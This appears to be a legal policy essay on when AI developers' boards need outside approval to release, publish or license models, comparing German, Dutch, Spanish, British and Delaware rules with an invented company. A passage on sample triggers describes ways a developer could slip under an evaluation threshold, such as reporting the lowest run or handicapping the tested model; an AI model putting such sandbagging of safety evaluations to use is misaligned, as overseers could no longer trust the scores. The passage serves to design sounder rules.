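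Bayer's case also counts against relying on judges. Germany already had an open test, and the courts' interpretation of it left the purchase to the board. In 2017 the Bayer shareholder Christian Strenger and the lawyer Klaus-Dieter Stephan drafted a new statute in response to the deal. Lutz Strohn, deputy head of the Federal Court of Justice's company-law senate until that year, thought existing law already required a vote in another huge deal, the merger of the gas companies Linde and Praxair. Hollerung reports that the great majority of writers disagreed. Bayer's case is therefore better evidence for requiring a shareholder vote on very large purchases than for letting courts decide when one is needed.

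### Three decisions at an invented developer

Elbmodell AG is an invented German stock corporation. Its by-laws state that its object is to develop AI models and operate them safely for customers. It earns €1 billion a year:

- 85% from hosted access to its most capable model
- 10% from consulting
- 5% from a small model that helps biologists design proteins

The company has €2 billion of assets on its balance sheet, mostly chips and cash. It has just finished training a successor to its most capable model. The new weights have a book value of €40 million, or 2% of the total, because the company treated most of the training costs as research expenses. The management board is considering three options for the new model.

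One option is for Elbmodell to offer the new model as a hosted service in place of the old one. This would affect 85% of revenue, which is above the threshold of roughly 80% that German lawyers derive from Holzmüller. But Elbmodell would keep the model, the customers and the income, with no subsidiary between them and the shareholders. Because the release also fits the by-laws and the company could switch the service off, the board would not need a shareholder vote.

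The board could instead publish the weights. The share of the business this affects depends on the measure. The new model is due to bring in 85% of revenue. If other firms offered it more cheaply and took 60% of that income, Elbmodell would lose 51% of its revenue. By book value, the weights are only 2% of the company.

Publishing the weights would not cause mediatisation either, because nothing would move into a subsidiary. A shareholder who wanted a vote could rely on the doctrine's other purpose, protecting the value of the shares. However, Elbmodell could still develop models and operate them for customers, so it would not have to amend its by-laws. A court would probably leave the decision to the board, even though publication could not be undone.

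Finally, the board could grant a larger rival an exclusive and permanent licence to the model for €3 billion and let Elbmodell's research staff move to the rival. Elbmodell would still own the model but could no longer use it, and the business that brings in 85% of its revenue would end. This decision, too, involves no subsidiary, and the Federal Court of Justice has not decided whether a disposal to an outsider can require Holzmüller approval.

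The shareholders have a better argument under the by-laws. Without its researchers or the right to use its best model, Elbmodell could hardly pursue its stated object, and it would need a shareholder vote to change that object. Rödl & Partner also lists the shutdown of significant parts of a company among the measures that may need approval. The rule on transfers of all assets would help less, because Elbmodell would keep its consulting business and the biology model, and a licence is not clearly a transfer. Even if the parties later cancelled the licence, they could not make the researchers return.

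| | Hosted release | Publication of the weights | Exclusive licence, researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the business | 85% of revenue | 85%, 51% or 2%, depending on the measure | 85% of revenue |
| Mediatisation | None | None | None through a subsidiary; the effect of disposals to outsiders is disputed |
| Close to a change of the by-laws | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Reversible | Largely | No | Partly in law, hardly in practice |
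| Shareholder vote under German law | Not needed | Probably not needed | Probably needed because of the by-laws |

If the board granted the licence without a necessary Holzmüller approval, the rival would normally keep its rights. Böffel discusses a possible exception, which two other writers proposed for purchases. Under this exception, the company could refuse to perform the contract if the other party must have realized that the board needed shareholder approval. A rival that took over most of a German company's business would have lawyers who knew the doctrine, so Elbmodell's shareholders might succeed with this argument.

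### Where the German test goes wrong for AI

The clearest Holzmüller case at Elbmodell would be moving the new model, the staff and the customers into a wholly owned subsidiary. The board would need a three-quarters majority, even though the same people would run the same model with the same safeguards and nobody outside the company would be in any more danger.

If German courts tried to solve this by dropping mediatisation and looking only at revenue, Elbmodell would need a vote on every new flagship model, because each one takes over its predecessor's 85% of revenue. It might also need a vote on an update that only made the model cheaper to run.

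A revenue test would still miss the biology model, which earns only 5% of revenue. According to Löbbe, scholars agreed that the doctrine does not apply below 10% of assets, revenue or profits, though they disagreed about every other threshold. Yet if that model could also help somebody make a virus more infectious, publishing its weights might be the most dangerous thing Elbmodell ever did.

Profit or market value would be no better than revenue, because they also measure a decision's effect on the company's owners. The judges in 1982 looked at membership rights and the value of the investment because the plaintiff was a shareholder. A hospital whose patient records are stolen by an attacker using Elbmodell's weights has no membership rights in the company. If the shareholders approved publication by a three-quarters majority, the board would have done everything Holzmüller could require,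 however dangerous the model was.

### An adapted test

Lawmakers could keep the German method, in which courts apply a general standard case by case, but change the standard. One possible wording is:

> The board needs higher approval before it releases a model, hands over its weights or disposes of the company's core capability if
>
> (a) the company could not promptly end the decision's effects by its own means, and
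>
> (b) the decision creates a realistic possibility of severe harm to people outside the company, or departs fundamentally from the purpose stated in the company's founding documents.

Under this test, a decision needs approval if it is irreversible and either risks severe harm or departs from the company's purpose. If irreversibility were enough, a developer would need approval to publish a weak, five-year-old model. Requiring both severe harm and a departure from purpose would let a company founded to publish its models release a dangerous one without approval.

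A court would need some idea of what "severe" means. Under California's SB-53, a catastrophic risk is one in which a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Judges could use these figures as a guide without dismissing smaller harms. "Realistic possibility" is harder to define, and judges would have to rely on the developer's own tests and expert witnesses.

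Elbmodell's hosted release would normally not need approval, because the company could cut off access. It might need approval if a user could get complete instructions for a biological weapon in one conversation. Switching off the service the next day would then be too late, and a court could find that the company could not end the effects of its decision. Much would depend on how well the filters had worked in testing.

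Publishing the weights would always meet condition (a), so whether the board needed approval would depend on how dangerous the model was. If the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 40% of its attempts after testers had removed the filters, the board would very probably need approval. It would also need approval to publish the dangerous biology model, no matter how little that model earned.

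The board might object that a competitor already has an equally capable model. This would be a good argument if the competitor's weights were public, since an attacker could download them, but a poor one if the competitor offered only a hosted service with working filters.

The exclusive licence might not increase the danger, because a rival with better security could be a safer owner. The board would still need approval, since Elbmodell could not promptly rebuild its research staff and would be giving up the purpose in its by-laws. The board would not need approval for a licence it could cancel at a month's notice, if the researchers stayed and the rival never received the weights.

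Founders could weaken the purpose part of the test by wording the company's purpose vaguely. If Elbmodell's stated purpose were only "to do business in software", the licence would hardly depart from it. Vague wording would not weaken the part about severe harm. The adapted test would also not cover a transfer into a subsidiary, so it would have to supplement Holzmüller rather than replace it.

Someone would have to be able to enforce the test. The individual shareholder whom Brondics had in mind might not want to sue, because a lawsuit costs money and publishing a model can raise the share price. The body whose approval the board needed would have a better reason to sue if the board did not ask for it.

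### Should judges make such a rule?

The critics who thought the 1982 ruling went too far can fairly say that a court overrides a choice elected legislators made when it adds to the general meeting's powers. The board also learns of the new rule only after it has acted.

In Gelatine, the Federal Court of Justice limited the intrusion by linking the duty to a power that shareholders already had and by normally leaving contracts with outsiders valid. Parliament could have abolished the doctrine at any time since 1982. It has changed the general meeting's powers in other ways, such as by adding a vote on managers' pay, but has left Holzmüller in place. This does not prove that parliament agrees with the doctrine, but it weakens the charge that judges defied parliament.

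The same defence would not work for the adapted test. The *Stock Corporation Act* gives the public no say over what a company releases, so judges would have no existing right to extend. They would also have fewer remedies to choose from than parliament. After the Federal Court of Justice gave up its rule on delisting, parliament passed a law in 2015 that generally gives shareholders an offer for their shares instead of a vote. For dangerous models, parliament could choose between a vote, a public licence and a ban, whereas a court hearing a shareholder's claim cannot set up a regulator.

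A German court could plausibly extend Holzmüller to Elbmodell's exclusive licence, which would end most of a business that the shareholders own. It would have much weaker grounds for requiring a vote on publishing a dangerous model, so parliament should make that rule. German companies have little room to adopt the test themselves. Section 23 of the *Stock Corporation Act* allows by-laws to depart from the Act only where it expressly permits this, so they generally cannot transfer management decisions to the shareholders. A supervisory board can require its own consent, but only for particular types of transaction.

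Delaware's courts would be even less likely to create such a rule, because the statute exempts the kind of transfer at issue in Holzmüller. But since 2005 the law has treated a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as the parent's own if the subsidiary sells them to an outsider. If Elbmodell were a Delaware company, its board could move the whole business into a wholly owned subsidiary without the stockholders' consent, but would need that consent before the subsidiary could sell substantially all of it.

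Delaware judges have also been reluctant to read the statute's own voting requirements broadly. In 2004 the newspaper company Hollinger International wanted to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph*, which made up roughly half of its business. Its controlling stockholder demanded a vote. The Court of Chancery refused to order one, holding that "substantially all" means "essentially everything". In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court let a company sell its assets for the buyer's shares and then dissolve. The result was the same as a merger, but the stockholders did not get the rights a merger would have given them.

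The Court of Chancery can stop directors who use lawful powers unfairly. The leading example is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), in which directors moved up the annual meeting to hinder stockholders who wanted to replace them. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors, but it was protecting a vote that the stockholders already had. A court that ordered a new vote on the release of a model would go much further.

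Delaware companies can write the test into their certificates of incorporation, and name the body that must approve, without waiting for a court to invent it. Judges would then interpret the wording much as they interpret a contract. This removes most of the objection to judicial law-making, since the company would have made the rule itself. But in an existing company, the board would first have to propose the amendment that limits its own power. Directors willing to do that may still prefer a list of specific decisions, so they know in advance what they are giving up.

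## The case for a written list of decisions that need approval

Directors who work from a written list can check before they act whether they need consent. It is hard, though, to foresee which decisions belong on the list. Lawmakers in the Netherlands and Spain, and a regulator in Britain, have written rules on which decisions need a shareholder vote. German law requires every stock corporation to keep a list of decisions that need its supervisory board's consent.

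### A general clause with listed cases

The Dutch rule comes closest to a written Holzmüller doctrine. Article 2:107a of the Dutch Civil Code, as it stands in the Eerste Kamer's *Burgerlijk Wetboek Boek 2* (2011), a consolidated text from the Dutch senate, applies to public companies. The board needs the general meeting's approval for any decision that importantly changes the identity or character of the company or its business. Some decisions always count as such a change:

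- transferring all or almost all of the business to a third party
- starting or ending a lasting cooperation with another company, if this has far-reaching significance
- buying or selling a stake in another company worth at least a third of the assets on the balance sheet

The article opens with a general test and then sets a fixed threshold of one third of the company's assets. A board that plans to buy another company for 40% of those assets therefore knows that it needs a vote. A purchase at 32% may still need one, because the general test also applies below the threshold.

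A simple majority is normally enough, according to Nolden and colleagues. As in Germany, the board can still bind the company if the approval is missing. Since Staatsblad's *Wet van 30 juni 2010 tot wijziging van Boek 2* (2010), the company must also give the works council, which represents the employees, a chance to state its view before calling the meeting. The council's chair may explain that view to the shareholders, but the vote is valid without it. An AI developer could give an independent safety tester the same right to speak before a vote, but no veto.

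The Dutch parliament acted after a court case, which fits Fleischer's remark about scandals. VEB (2024), a Dutch shareholders' association, describes a dispute over whether the board of the company HBG should have put a bid to its shareholders. The Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court for company disputes, ruled that the board had a duty to consult them. The Supreme Court disagreed, and article 2:107a followed in 2004.

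The Dutch list helps if Elbmodell, the invented developer, grants an exclusive licence that ends 85% of its revenue and takes away its researchers. That would very probably change the character of the business, and might count as a transfer of almost all of it. Publishing the weights matches none of the listed cases. A shareholder would have to argue that giving away its best model changes the company's character, which again depends on an open test.

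### ABN AMRO's sale of LaSalle

Three years after the article took effect, the Dutch courts had to decide whether a board could need shareholder approval for a deal the article did not cover. Two bidders wanted to buy the bank ABN AMRO. The board favoured a friendly offer from Barclays over a joint offer from Royal Bank of Scotland, Santander and Fortis. Meanwhile, ABN AMRO agreed to sell its American subsidiary LaSalle to Bank of America for $21 billion.

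The sale was far below the fixed threshold. A bank's loans count as assets, so ABN AMRO's balance sheet totaled almost €1 trillion, and the price of LaSalle was less than 2% of that.

On May 3, 2007, the Enterprise Chamber nevertheless froze the sale. *The ABN AMRO Bank Case Revisited*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the judges found selling LaSalle without a vote unacceptable only because the sale was connected with the competing offers for the whole bank. They relied entirely on "reasonableness and fairness", a general principle of Dutch law.

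The Attorney-General, who advises the Supreme Court, recommended reversing the decision. According to *Advice Attorney-General in ABN AMRO Bank Case*, he thought fairness could give the shareholders a power found in neither the statute nor the articles of association, but only in very special circumstances and only if lawyers widely accepted that the power existed. He found no such consensus.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on July 13. According to Frielink (2007), *Supreme Court Decision in ABN AMRO Bank (LaSalle) Case*, the court reasoned that shareholders' wish to sell at the highest price did not oblige the board to consult them about LaSalle, and that Bank of America and Barclays also had interests that deserved protection. The court also wanted to avoid unnecessary uncertainty about a contract the board had been entitled to sign.

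The freeze lasted ten weeks. Under a doctrine like Holzmüller, the Supreme Court might have upheld the Enterprise Chamber's reasoning, and every later seller would have had to wonder whether a takeover battle meant that an ordinary sale needed a shareholder vote. Because parliament had written a list of decisions that needed approval, the Supreme Court could leave a deal outside that list to the board.

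The board's own judgment looks poor. VEB reports that the shareholders eventually received about €10 billion more than the board had expected when it backed Barclays. VEB is not a neutral observer, because it had gone to court against the bank's management. The figure is also poor evidence that a vote on LaSalle would have helped, since the rival group stayed interested without LaSalle and the shareholders got the extra money anyway.

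LaSalle shows that an approval requirement can fail if it uses the wrong measure. A threshold of a third of a bank's assets is so high that hardly any sale can reach it. A trigger based on assets also fails at an AI developer, but there the reason is that the weights have a low book value.

### Spain and Britain at 25%

Article 160(f) of Spain's *Capital Companies Act*, which parliament added in 2014, lets the general meeting decide whether to buy essential assets, sell them or contribute them to another company. The law presumes that an asset is essential if the transaction's value exceeds 25% of the assets in the last approved balance sheet. A board can rebut this presumption, perhaps by showing that it was only swapping one office building for another. A shareholder can also argue that a factory worth 15% of the company's assets is essential because the company makes everything there.

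The words "contributing them to another company" cover what J.F. Müller & Sohn did with its harbour business. For listed companies, article 511 bis goes further and expressly covers the transfer of essential activities to a dependent company, even if the parent keeps full ownership. Spanish shareholders therefore do not have to rely on courts to recognise mediatisation.

The Dutch and Spanish rules would probably both have given Bayer's shareholders a vote on the Monsanto acquisition. The $63 billion price was about three quarters of Bayer's total assets, which were roughly €74 billion at the end of 2015.

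The Spanish threshold also suits AI models better than a test of book value, because it is based on the size of the deal. Elbmodell's new weights make up only 2% of its balance sheet, but the rival would pay €3 billion for the exclusive licence, and the threshold for a company with €2 billion of assets is €500 million. A court would still have to decide whether such a licence is a disposal. The presumption would not apply if Elbmodell published the weights, because nobody would pay for them, even though publication is the one decision that cannot be reversed.

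Britain used 25% as a fixed trigger for a shareholder vote, but later dropped the vote requirement. Companies in the stricter "premium" segment of the London market had to compare each large deal with their own size, for example by dividing the price by their market value. At 25% or more, the deal needed a shareholder vote and a detailed circular. A company worth £4 billion therefore had to ask its shareholders before paying £1 billion for another business.

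Since July 29, 2024, such a company only has to announce the deal, with more information than usual. According to Better Regulation's *UKLR changes for listed companies*, it needs neither a prior vote nor a circular, and there is an exception for deals in the ordinary course of business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which wrote the new rules, expected them to allow greater risk. It thought they better reflected the appetite for risk that the economy needs to grow, according to IR Society's *FCA overhauls listing rules to boost growth and innovation*. CMS's *Practical consequences of the changes to the FCA listing rules* (2024) lists simplifying the rules and reducing companies' paperwork as further aims. Manifest's *FCA overhauls listing rules in final reforms* (2024) quotes the FCA as describing a "significant split" in the responses to some of its proposals.

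The regulator still lists some events that need a vote. Cooley's *FCA Publishes Final UK Listing Rules* (2024) names several, including the cancellation of a listing and a reverse takeover, in which a company buys a business so large that it in effect becomes that business. Size alone no longer triggers a vote, but a deal may still need one because of its effect on the company or its shareholders.

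The British change is weak evidence against a list for AI models. Investors can accept more risk in return for growth because they would share in the growth, but people whose hospital or power supply is at risk from a published model have not agreed to that trade. Replacing a vote with an announcement would also achieve little for published weights, since announcing a release afterwards cannot undo it.

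### The supervisory board's list in Germany

German companies have an alternative to Holzmüller in the list of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent under section 111(4) of the *Stock Corporation Act*. The full board must vote on adding items to the list, but the Act allows it to leave individual requests to a committee.

The list is fairly easy to operate because any member of either board can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks of the invitation, and absent members can vote in writing. The supervisory board may also inspect the company's books and hire experts. At Elbmodell, it could commission an outside laboratory to test the new model with its filters removed and read the full results before voting.

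If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can drop its plan, revise it and ask again, or appeal to the general meeting. The appeal needs a three-quarters majority to succeed, and the by-laws may not raise that majority or add conditions.

A careful management board would hesitate to ask shareholders for approval, because it would have to reveal the disagreement to the market and could not safely explain a refusal that concerned an unfixed security flaw.

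The right of appeal is still a serious weakness for AI. A supervisory board might refuse publication because the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and shareholders who expected publication to raise the share price could overrule it. The law allows this because it treats the supervisory board's consent as a safeguard for the company, which the company's owners can waive.

### How a Delaware developer could write its list

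A Delaware developer has more freedom and can put the list in its certificate of incorporation, attach it to a class of stock or agree to it in a contract with a stockholder.

A list in the certificate is public, and it is hard to change because the board must propose any amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must normally approve it. That may be little protection if the founders control both the board and a majority of the stock. The certificate should therefore also require the approver's consent to any change to the list.

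A company can make the approver a stockholder by creating a special class of stock. It issues a single share with no claim on profits to a foundation and requires the separate consent of that class for certain actions. Anthropic's trust holds a share of this kind, but its special right is to elect directors. The same legal technique could give a share a veto over publication. Delaware law normally also gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, so the foundation could block an amendment removing its veto.

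The contract route is newer. Section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company agree by contract with current or future stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the prior consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". Those persons or bodies do not have to be stockholders, so a foundation with one share could sign an agreement that requires a panel of outside scientists to consent to every publication of weights.

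The board can sign such a contract without a stockholder vote, which makes it the quickest route for an existing company. But the contract may not contradict the certificate, and it may not contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in the certificate, according to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024). The contract is easier to undo, because the company and the stockholder can normally agree to end it. If the company breaks its promise, the stockholder has the usual remedies for breach of contract. A foundation would struggle to prove its losses from a publication, so it would want the contract to say that a court may stop the company before it publishes.

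### The Moelis litigation

Delaware's legislature wrote section 122(18) because of a dispute over a list of corporate actions that needed one person's consent. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the agreement required his consent for 18 categories of action, including issuing preferred stock and taking on more than $20 million of debt.

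A firefighters' pension fund that had owned shares since 2014 sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that several of the provisions were invalid because they took decisions away from the board, contrary to section 141(a). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) notes that the court thought the same provisions would have been valid if the founder had put them in the certificate of incorporation.

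Many other companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. On July 17, 2024, the governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024). The act added section 122(18) but did not decide the pending case.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment on January 20, 2026. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain the reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. A provision that the law would never allow is void, and anyone can challenge it at any time. But this company could lawfully have put the founder's consent rights in its certificate, so they were at most voidable. A court can reject a challenge to a voidable provision as too late, and the fund had waited nine years without a good explanation.

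The founder got his veto rights back, but the judges did not decide whether the agreement was lawful when he signed it. This hardly matters for new agreements, because section 122(18) now permits them. The dispute still shows developers that the choice of document affects who can challenge a list, and that the time for suing starts to run sooner if the list is published early.

The Moelis list also shows a problem with fixed dollar thresholds. A $20 million loan is a major step for a small firm but becomes routine as the firm grows, so more and more ordinary business needs the founder's consent.

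### Four sample triggers for AI

An AI developer could begin its list with the words "Without the approver's consent, the company shall not" and add four items:

1. release a model that solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks in a named hacking evaluation with its filters switched off
2. publish the weights of its most capable model for the first time
3. move the weights of a model to computers outside the company's control
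4. grant an exclusive licence to its most capable model or to the software it uses to build models

Test results vary from run to run, so a model near the capability threshold can score on either side of it. Suppose a model's true success rate is 53% and each task is an independent attempt. It will score below 50% in about one run out of four. If the developer runs the evaluation three times and reports the lowest score, it has a better than even chance of avoiding the approval requirement. The list should therefore use the average of all runs and require the developer to report every one. An outside tester should run the evaluation, since a developer could also lower the score by giving the model poor tools or too little time. A hacking evaluation will not detect a model that is dangerous only in biology, so the developer needs a separate threshold for each serious danger.

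The list starts to produce false alarms after the first approval. If a model scores 60 and the developer releases a slightly faster version every month, each version needs consent again. The list could exempt any version that scores no more than five points above an approved model, but the comparison should always be with the last model the approver considered. If each exempt version became the new starting point, four five-point increases could raise the score from 60 to 80 without another vote.

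Publication of the top model's weights is much easier to recognize, because the files are either available for download or not. But a developer could get around the words "most capable". If it kept a stronger model for internal use, it could publish its best commercial model and truthfully describe it as its second best. It could also publish a smaller model that was trained on the top model's answers and has most of the same abilities. A better trigger would cover any model that was the company's most capable released model at any time in the past two years, and any model trained mainly on the outputs of such a model.

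Even then, Elbmodell could publish its biology model without approval, since it was never the company's most capable model overall, unless the model crossed a capability threshold. The trigger would also cause many false alarms at a company such as Moonshot, which routinely publishes its flagship weights. A small start-up would need consent to publish a model far weaker than dozens already available. The developer could exempt models that score well below published competitors on every evaluation in the list, but then a simple trigger would depend on test scores again.

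The rule on moving weights, by contrast, covers too much. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so the weights of an ordinary hosted model are stored on machines the developer doesn't own. Read literally, the rule would require consent for each new data center and for lending a model to a government laboratory for safety tests. The developer could exempt a host or tester that is bound by contract to delete the weights and has no technical means of copying them.

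The same trigger does not cover a sale of shares. Elbmodell could put its weights in a wholly owned subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. The files would stay on the same computers but have a new owner. The parent in the Cologne case lost control of its most important business in a similar way. The list should therefore treat losing control of a company that holds the weights like handing over the weights themselves.

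The main gap in the exclusive-licence trigger is that it misses non-exclusive licences. In a licence-and-hire deal like the one between Nvidia and Poolside, the seller may keep the right to use its own software but have nobody left who can develop it. A broader trigger would also cover any licence to a buyer that hires more than a quarter of the seller's research staff within a year. A buyer could avoid this trigger by hiring just under a quarter, or by waiting for people to resign and apply. The company cannot stop its staff from leaving, so the approver can block only the licence.

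Many exclusive licences are harmless. Elbmodell might let one reseller offer its model in Japan for three years, or give a drug company sole use of the biology model, which brings in 5% of revenue. Following the Spanish method, the trigger could apply only when the licensed products bring in more than 25% of revenue. Both deals would then be exempt, but the €3 billion licence would not. This limit suits a trigger that protects the company's core business. Adding it to the rules on publishing or moving weights would be a mistake, because the danger there has little to do with revenue.

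### How a number ages

California's SB-53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that a developer can check before it has a model to test. Reaching it would take about 29 days with 100,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second. Developers that exceed the threshold must publish information about the model, but they do not need anyone's consent to release it. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

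A developer can predict before training whether it will cross a computing-power threshold, because it knows how many chips it will use and for how long. It cannot lower the count by testing carelessly. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A list that used computing power could even require approval before training starts, which would be impossible if the requirement depended on testing the finished model.

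But computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes. Suppose better methods halve each year the computing needed for a given level of ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028. From 2026 on, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without crossing the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips became cheaper, more companies would cross it with models that were no longer remarkable.

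A lower number would close some of the gaps but produce more false alarms. California's legislature anticipated the problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the legislature can change the number. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission itself adjust that figure.

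Developers face the same choice between a threshold that is hard to weaken and one that is easy to update. A German supervisory board can revise its list at its next meeting, but a Delaware company that puts a test score in its certificate of incorporation may need a stockholder vote to change it. Section 102 of Delaware's corporation law offers a way round this by allowing a certificate to refer to outside facts, including a decision by a named person or body, if it explains clearly how those facts operate.

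The certificate could require consent for every model above "the score last set by the safety panel" and allow the panel to set only scores between 30 and 60. The panel could then change the score within days when an evaluation became outdated, but it could not quietly give up the veto by setting it at 100.

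## Whether shareholders are the right body to hold the veto

A developer that lists the decisions needing consent must also say who gives it. Dutch and Spanish law name the shareholders, as did the German judges in Holzmüller. Perhaps a board should not publish dangerous weights on its own, but shareholders may be the wrong people to ask, because they would profit while outsiders suffered most of the harm.

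### Who profits and who is harmed

Suppose Elbmodell, the invented developer, has a stock market value of €10 billion, and publishing its new model would add €500 million. Publishing it would also create a 1% chance that criminals use the weights to cause €100 billion of damage to hospitals, power companies and their customers. The expected damage is €1 billion, twice the gain, so society as a whole should expect to lose from publication.

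Even if lawsuits ruined the company, the shareholders would lose only the value of their shares. A 1% chance of losing €10 billion is an expected loss of about €100 million, so publication would leave them roughly €400 million ahead in expectation. They have a strong financial reason to vote for it, and company law does not require them to consider the hospitals' losses.

The calculation changes if the shareholders also own the businesses that would be harmed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that the largest funds own part of nearly every large company, so they cannot escape damage that spreads across the economy. If a fund owns 5% of Elbmodell and 5% of every other listed company, and half of the damage falls on listed companies, the fund can expect to gain €25 million from publication but lose €5 million on its Elbmodell shares and €25 million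 on the others. It should vote against publication because it expects a small net loss of €5 million, but it would still be ignoring the half of the damage that falls on public hospitals and private individuals.

The argument for giving shareholders the veto is that they have money at stake, so they have a reason to study a proposal before they vote. A trustee who owns no shares loses no money by blocking a model that would have been harmless and useful. That mistake is also hard to see, because nobody can name the patients whom an unreleased medical model would have helped, but shareholders at least notice the lost revenue. A mission body may also answer to very few people. Anthropic's trustees, for example, choose their own successors.

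Wang suggests that the more authority someone has over AI, the more of the consequences they should bear. Shareholders meet this standard when the company sells its core capability, because they lose money if the price is too low. Neither shareholders nor a mission body meet it when the company publishes a dangerous model. The potential victims do, but they can hardly vote on a release except through a public authority. Wang does not go that far, because he has in mind businesses that use AI systems.

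### What a required vote did to British takeovers

No company is known to have asked its shareholders to approve an AI model, so the best evidence on how owners use a veto comes from takeovers. *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2016) studied the former British rule that required a shareholder vote when a company bought a business more than 25% of its own size. A company buying a business 26% of its size is much like one buying a business 24% of its size, so whether a company near the threshold had to hold a vote was almost random.

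The researchers took a random half of the acquisitions that listed British non-financial companies made between 1992 and 2010. They removed very small deals and those announced alongside other news, such as interim results. This left 1,264 deals, of which 383 needed a shareholder vote. For each deal, they measured how far the buyer's share price moved in the three days around the announcement, after subtracting the market's movement.

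Shareholders approved every deal that reached a vote. They may have approved whatever managers proposed, or managers may have proposed only deals they expected shareholders to accept. Buyers' shares rose by 2.5% on average when a vote was required and by 0.8% when it was not. Among deals worth between 15% and 35% of the buyer's market value, the averages were 3.0% and 0.8%. If shareholders approved whatever managers proposed, requiring a vote should have made no difference to the share price.

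In money, shareholders gained $13.6 billion from the deals that needed a vote and lost $3 billion on the others. (The others could show a loss despite their positive average because a small percentage fall at a very large buyer outweighs many gains at small ones.)

Becht and colleagues also looked for signs that managers had avoided the rule, but found neither a cluster of deals just below 25% nor a gap just above it. Buyers seem to have made much the same purchases but paid less for them. Premiums for listed targets were lower when a vote was required. Of the 20 such deals that a database recorded as withdrawn, 14 went to a rival bidder, often American, that did not face the same rule.

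A shareholder vote can matter even if it never takes place. In 2010 the insurer Prudential agreed to buy the Asian life insurance business of the American company AIG. Prudential's shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days, and an influential firm that advises funds on voting recommended a vote against. A hedge fund's public criticism forced the chief executive to offer less, AIG refused the lower price, and the deal collapsed. Managers would regard a defeat as "a strong vote of no confidence", according to *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Polo, Becht and Rossi, 2019), a later summary of the research.

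The total of 1,264 deals overstates the evidence at the threshold. The researchers could calculate all four of the rule's measures of size for only 249 deals, and the calculation put 29 of those on the wrong side of the threshold. Shareholders also received a detailed circular with the vote, so some of the benefit may have come from better information rather than the veto.

The study is an even weaker guide to AI. It concerns the buyer's shareholders, whereas an AI developer that gives up its core capability is the seller. A rise in the share price also shows only that investors expect to earn more. If publishing Elbmodell's dangerous model added €500 million to the company's value, the decision would count as a success by this measure.

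### How American buyers avoided a vote

In a takeover, American stock exchanges require the buyer's shareholders to vote only if the buyer issues new shares equal to about 20% or more of its existing ones. Managers can therefore avoid a vote by paying partly in cash. When the American food company Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, thought the price was too high. Kraft had already sent out voting papers, but according to Becht and colleagues, it then changed the financing so that it no longer needed a vote.

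Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, looked for buyers using cash to avoid a shareholder vote in 5,223 American deals from 1995 to 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares. For example, a company worth $10 billion that buys a $2.5 billion business entirely in shares issues 25% more of them and needs a vote. If it pays $600 million of the price in cash, it issues only 19% more and doesn't need one.

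Deals that mixed cash and shares clustered just below the 20% line, but those paid entirely in shares did not, since managers have much less control over exactly how many shares the buyer issues in an all-share deal. That number depends on a long negotiation over the price and on how many of the target's options and convertible securities turn into shares.

The researchers then compared mixed deals that had probably been structured to avoid a vote with all-share deals that required one. On announcement, shares in the buyers that seemed to avoid a vote did at least 3 percentage points worse, a difference of about $96 million for an average buyer worth $3.2 billion. These buyers also paid premiums at least 12% higher. In the year before the bid, they had issued more shares, cut payments to shareholders and built up cash.

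This comparison can't show that avoiding the vote caused the losses, because managers who avoid votes may also be worse at choosing companies to buy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden differences could explain the result, so they also compared all-share deals just above and just below the threshold for requiring a vote. Returns were 4.3 percentage points higher when a vote was required, and the effect was concentrated in companies with many institutional investors, such as pension funds.

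For AI developers, the role of institutional investors may be the most useful finding. Where institutions owned more of the company, managers who might have avoided a vote were less likely to do so, and the vote did more good. A vote seems to work when informed outsiders own enough shares to worry the managers, but at several leading developers such outsiders own too few.

### Votes on AI at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

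Shareholders of American companies can put their own proposals to the annual meeting. Most are requests for a report or a policy, and the board can usually ignore them even if they pass. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The one with the most support in 2026, 18.4% at Amazon, was about how AI and data centers would affect the company's climate targets.

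Founders distort some of these figures. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten proposals that other shareholders had put forward. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates what would have happened without the ten-vote shares, assuming that all their holders voted with the board:

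| Proposal at Alphabet | Support as counted | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
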